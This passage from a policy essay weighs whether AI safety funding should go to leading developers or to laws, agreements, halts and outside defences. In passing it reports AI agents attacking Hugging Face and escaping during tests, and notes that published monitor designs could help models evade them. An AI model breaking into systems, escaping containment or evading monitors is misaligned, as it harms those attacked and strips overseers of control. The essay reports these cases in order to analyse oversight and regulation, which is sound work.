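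Whatever a developer publishes years before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness gives up little advantage. A developer could publish freely now and become secretive later, but then rivals could not treat its openness as a promise to share the benefits.

Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish much of their work anyway, so a general policy of openness would speed up other research more than safety research. Funders can avoid this by paying to publish only safety methods and evidence of risk. A training method that makes models both safer and more capable is a harder case, because companies that used it to make their models safer would also advance faster.

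### Partial failures and repeated races

These models leave out much of what happened in 2026. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when the first AI either works or causes a disaster. Real systems can fail partially, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Such accidents can teach every developer, not only the one responsible, that the risk is higher than it thought, so the models are probably too pessimistic in this respect. But a series of small accidents can also make people complacent.

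Developers also choose between speed and safety many times, so they can respond to what their rivals did before. Suppose Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated, and each player holds back until the other starts, after which both start in every round. A player who starts first gains 1/4 once and then loses 1/2 in each later round. Holding back is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in three.

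*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a repeated race responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This partly contradicts the idea that a longer lead makes the race safer, since a follower may take more risks instead of giving up.

Such games differ from a real race to superintelligence in who bears the harm, though. In the version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a company advances by 1 with safe development and 1.5 with unsafe development, and the race ends after a number of rounds unknown to the players. Each unsafe choice increases the chance of a setback for the company that makes it. In a real race, much of the damage would fall on everyone else, so companies might take more risks than the players do.

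Repeated interaction also stops encouraging restraint if one developer can gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would not have to fear retaliation, because its rivals could no longer harm it. If companies believed that the next training run might decide the race, a history of mutual restraint would give them little reason to hold back.

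## Broader approaches compared with concentrating on the leaders

People can work on AI safety without working with a leading developer. They can pay for safety research that anyone may use, campaign for laws that bind every large developer, press for agreements to slow AI down, or build defences against the damage it might do. All of this can help whichever developer is ahead, so nobody has to guess which one will win. But none of it gives a funder much influence over what a particular company does in a crisis.

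### Published safety research

A funder pays for a published method only once, however many developers adopt it. Such work can also outlast the team that began it, as the superalignment team's research on weaker models supervising stronger ones did. Jan Leike, who helped lead that team, later co-wrote *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (2026), which studies the same problem. Chan and colleagues cite that paper as a case in which AI systems, working by themselves, found better solutions to a safety problem than human experts did.

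If AI can do this kind of research, published problems become more useful, because every developer can have its own systems work on them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could support safety research with tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if somebody makes one that meets a stated standard). For example, a defence ministry might promise to buy the first tool that reliably finds hidden loyalties in a model.

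The weakness of free monitors built by outsiders is that developers may not use them. Such a monitor would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not switched on the monitors it already had. Outside researchers also can't test their methods on unreleased models, and publishing how a monitor works helps anyone trying to evade it, possibly including future models trained on the text.

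### Rules for every large developer

A law can make a developer use a method it would otherwise ignore. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in this direction. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU postponed part of the Act this year, but the delay concerns "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

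The Commission's AI Office, which supervises those developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes of their agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Mandatory reporting therefore misses any incident that the developer hasn't noticed.

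Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the reach of the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests, so it may not apply. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could instead treat the escapes as failures to assess the risks of internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption covers the escapes, the Act will miss the stage at which an intelligence explosion would begin, since developers use their strongest models internally first.

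The penalties would also deter ordinary businesses better than companies racing for dominance. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion, about a tenth of 1 per cent of the valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November. That would hardly deter managers who expected a decisive advantage. Losing access to European customers would hurt more, but it would not stop a company from using the same model for research in California. Enforcement is also slow. Formal proceedings over the July break-in at Hugging Face would start five or six months after it happened, while in the worked example of accelerating research, the last six doublings of software quality take less than seven months in total.

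In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Chan and colleagues criticise existing reporting laws for either not adequately covering AI research inside the companies or not specifying which measurements to report.

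Other states have found it hard to follow. A bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers and let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, has since won a Senate seat. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he plans to bring the bill back.

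Congress may go further than the states or override their laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would originally have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline in November under which stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, so a bill like this has a better chance in 2027. However, their majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential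 veto.

These American bills are narrower than they may sound. Both the FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), and the Utah bill reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. The thresholds spare small businesses, but they could miss a dangerous one. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about a ninth as many in two years. A start-up that worked only on self-improving AI might also have no revenue.

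### Seeing and controlling automated research

Chan and colleagues would extend such rules to the automation of AI research itself. They want governments to consider standard reports covering three subjects:

- How likely an explosion is. This requires figures on how each company divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI researchers.
- Whether one has begun, judged by the share of research that AI produces and how fast algorithms are improving.
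- How well people still oversee the work, including who decides to give AI systems a larger role and what has gone wrong so far.

Companies don't yet report such figures systematically, so governments would learn a lot from even basic reporting. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could evaluate models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently. The American nuclear regulator set a precedent by stationing inspectors at power plants. Unlike the evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI, these inspectors have legal authority.

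They also propose stronger constraints. A government could allow development to continue only if monitoring is adequate, or limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period. It could also prepare with data-centre operators to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to run risky tests on networks with no outside connection.

Most of this would have to be in place before an intelligence explosion began, because the explosion would outpace ordinary lawmaking. A law could require a review whenever software quality doubled in less than three months. In the worked example, the third doubling would trigger the review ten and a half months after full automation, nearly seven months before research reached ten times today's pace. The law would work only if the regulator had honest measurements from inside the company.

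Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed controls to slow every company except a favoured one. That would create the single winner that many supporters of regulation want to prevent. A limit would be harder to abuse if it applied equally to every developer and the president could not dismiss the regulator at will.

### Agreements to slow down or stop

A developer that slows down alone may fall behind, but an agreement could slow all of them together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Of these, only the evaluators are in place so far.

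Besides providing more time, an agreement to limit the pace of progress could, if it held, prevent a small lead from becoming a decisive advantage. If every developer had to keep to today's rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, a three-month lead would keep the capability ratio at about 1.6. Under accelerating progress, the ratio passes 10 by month 17. With such a limit in place, the argument for concentrating on the likely winner would be much weaker.

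Existing agreements do not limit the pace of AI development. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI's owner SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises about internal controls, a team to check them, and outside audits, which Trump called "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and accepted some deadlines. They are to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. These deadlines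 make the accord easier to check, but a company that misses them faces no penalty.

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese governments as announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the subject, which Washington calls super intelligence and Beijing calls AI. The dialogue is meant to cover safety, model testing and human oversight, according to Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*.

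In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent added that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". An incident channel is still worth having because it could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it falls far short of a verified limit.

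Barnett and Scher go much further, proposing that countries first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it to halt frontier development. The halt would last, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to think development could resume safely. They argue that even people who reject a halt should want the Off Switch, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

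They rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for a harmful order that nobody can later change. No other course they consider does as well. But the rating assumes the halt works, and they concede a halt would be hard to implement, delay AI's benefits and not be a complete strategy. The argument also rests on their belief that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. Someone who put that chance at 2 per cent might not want to delay benefits such as new medicines for decades.

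Verification is the hardest part. Frontier training now needs many thousands of advanced chips, so inspectors could count chips and monitor the data centres that hold them. But Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought many Nvidia chips, helped supply restricted ones to China. The Commerce Department also waited until November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips abroad. If the American government has trouble tracking chips that American companies design, an international inspectorate would too. A long halt would also have to restrict research, because if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the hardware needed for a given model would shrink 243-fold in five years.

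Political support for a halt is low but growing. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. But the Republican president, who would have to negotiate a halt with China, has promised the opposite.

### Defences outside the developers

Defences can limit the harm from an AI system no matter who built it. They also make a decisive advantage harder to gain, because a leader needs a larger lead to overcome rivals who have patched their networks and prepared for sabotage.

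Cyber security looks like the more promising field. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI there, since finding a flaw and writing a repair are both digital work. Installing the repair is often slower, especially in power and water systems. A discovery that broke common encryption would be harder still to repair, because banks, hospitals and governments would all have to replace theirs. CNA reports that at the meeting on 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. For now, that leaves time to replace old systems before a more threatening discovery.

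AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but biology favours the attacker because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person after another. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for better medical countermeasures now. Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive technology can keep up at all, because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. Their doubt seems justified for vaccines developed after an outbreak, but less so for measures that work against many diseases and can be ready in advance, such as masks and cleaner indoor air.

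Defences against a seizure of power are less familiar. Chan and colleagues suggest giving legislatures and courts their own AI tools, and making sure citizens have AI good enough to detect and document unlawful uses. These measures would help most against a ruler who still needed some officials to cooperate.

None of this would reliably stop a superintelligent system trying to do harm, since it could look for an undefended route. Developers also need some defences inside their own companies. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents have the same access as trusted insiders to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could influence the systems it helps to build.

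### Five developers and five points to spend

In an illustration with invented numbers, five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A funder can lower these risks by five percentage points in total, either all at the leader or one point at each developer.

In the single-winner case, suppose the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the other four have 10 per cent each. The total risk starts at 5 per cent. If the funder spends everything on the leader, the leader's risk falls to zero and the total falls to 0.4 × 5, or 2 per cent. Splitting the money evenly lowers each developer's risk by one point and leaves the total at 4 per cent, so concentrating is better.

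In the many-developer case, the earlier formula for independent failures gives a starting risk of about 22.6 per cent. Spending everything on the leader reduces this to 1 − 0.95⁴, and spending one point on each developer reduces it to 1 − 0.96⁵, both of which are about 18.5 per cent.

On these figures the funder should concentrate on the leader, because doing so reduces risk a lot in the single-winner case and is almost as good as spreading in the many-developer case. But returns usually fall as effort is added, as in the earlier staffing model. Suppose the funder has five units of effort, and the first unit at any developer reduces that developer's risk by one percentage point. The table shows the results of spending all five units on the leader when each further unit achieves less. Spreading them still leaves a risk of 4 per cent in the single-winner case and about 18.5 per cent in the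 many-developer case.

| What each further unit at the leader achieves | Total cut in the leader's risk | Risk left, single winner | Risk left, many developers | Chance of a single winner above which concentrating is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the one before | 5.0 points | 2.0% | 18.5% | 4% |
| 80% as much | 3.4 points | 3.0% | 19.9% | 58% |
| Half as much | 1.9 points | 3.8% | 21.0% | 94% |

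If returns do not fall, a funder should concentrate even if they think a single winner is only 5 per cent likely. If returns halve with each additional unit, the funder should concentrate only if they are almost certain of a single winner. The rate at which returns fall may therefore be more important to estimate than the probability of a decisive advantage. Even if a single winner is certain, the best way to divide five units when returns halve is to give three to the leader and one to each of two others, which leaves 3.75 per cent.

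A funder can rarely lower every developer's risk by one point directly. A defence that stopped one catastrophe in five, whoever caused it, would have the same effect, as would a law that cut each developer's risk by a fifth. But a campaign for such a law can fail. Suppose it costs all five units and lowers every developer's risk by two points if it succeeds. In the many-developer case, it would need nearly a 50% chance of success to match spending the units directly at constant returns.

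The total is much higher with many developers partly because the example gives each developer the same 5 per cent risk in both cases. A company that dominated the world would have more ways to do harm than one of five equals, so these figures are not a reason to create a single winner.

### What would tip the choice

The speed of a takeoff affects which kinds of work could matter. If it lasted a few months, only laws and defences already in place and people already inside the companies could affect the outcome. If it lasted several years, governments could pass laws, see how companies evaded them and close the gaps. People often treat a forecast of a fast takeoff as a reason to work inside the leading company, but it is equally a reason to pass laws early, with provisions that can be triggered without another vote.

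Long leads favour concentrating safety effort on the leaders because they make a single winner more likely and easier to identify. Another model has typically taken the top place on Epoch's index after about seven weeks, which suggests spreading effort across several developers for now. This would change if a developer stopped releasing its best models and kept pulling ahead, though outsiders would probably find out late.

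How easily methods spread between developers can matter more than either. In the example with constant returns, suppose the other four developers copy enough of the leader's work to lower their own risks by one percentage point each. Concentrating effort on the leader then leaves a risk of 1.6 per cent in the single-winner case and about 15 per cent in the many-developer case, both lower than if the effort were divided among the developers. This advantage disappears if the leader keeps its researchers' methods secret.

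Laws that target only the largest developers reduce the difference between the two approaches. A law like the FRONTIER Act might mostly cover five companies, so campaigning for it would also concentrate on the leaders, and the law could impose penalties that a donor can't. Once such a law was in force, paying a leader's staff to do what it already required would achieve little. Private money would do more to address gaps in the law's coverage and enforcement, such as companies' internal use of AI for research, developers just below the threshold, and regulators with too few staff to read the reports they receive.

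### Whether the two approaches help each other

Safety work at the leading developers and broader measures can support each other. Legislators need to know which measurements reveal an acceleration, and people who have worked at a frontier developer know this best. Chan and colleagues, who call for mandatory reporting, include senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Laws also make insiders more effective. A safety researcher whose manager wants to skip a test can say that the law requires it, and a whistleblower law like the one proposed in Utah would make it safer for a researcher who fears dismissal to talk to outsiders.

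Warnings from inside the industry can also strengthen the case for restraint, because they can be harder to dismiss than the same warnings from outside it. In a November essay, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Ansari called for a pause and a ban when she shared the essay.

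The opposing view is that funding safety work at the leading developers weakens the case for restraint. A company with a respected safety team can tell legislators that it already has the problem under control. The accord illustrates the danger, since the White House chose self-policing when many people were calling for binding rules. The team's members might otherwise have drafted laws or run campaigns, and if they own shares in the company, a halt would cost them money. If Barnett and Scher are right that every course except a halt is unacceptably dangerous, making the leader look safer could be worse than doing nothing.

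This objection can hold even if extinction is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a halt that would prevent catastrophe, and that safety work at the leaders lowers this chance to 5 per cent because it reassures politicians. The work then has to remove more than about a twentieth of the remaining risk to do net good. Good safety work might well manage that, though a token team might not.

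The loss would be smaller if the funder paid people who remained free to criticise the company. For example, METR's staff at Anthropic can disagree with it publicly, so Anthropic risks being contradicted if it cites their presence as an endorsement. An unrestricted grant, or a researcher whose contract forbade criticism, would give the company the same reputational benefit with much less risk.
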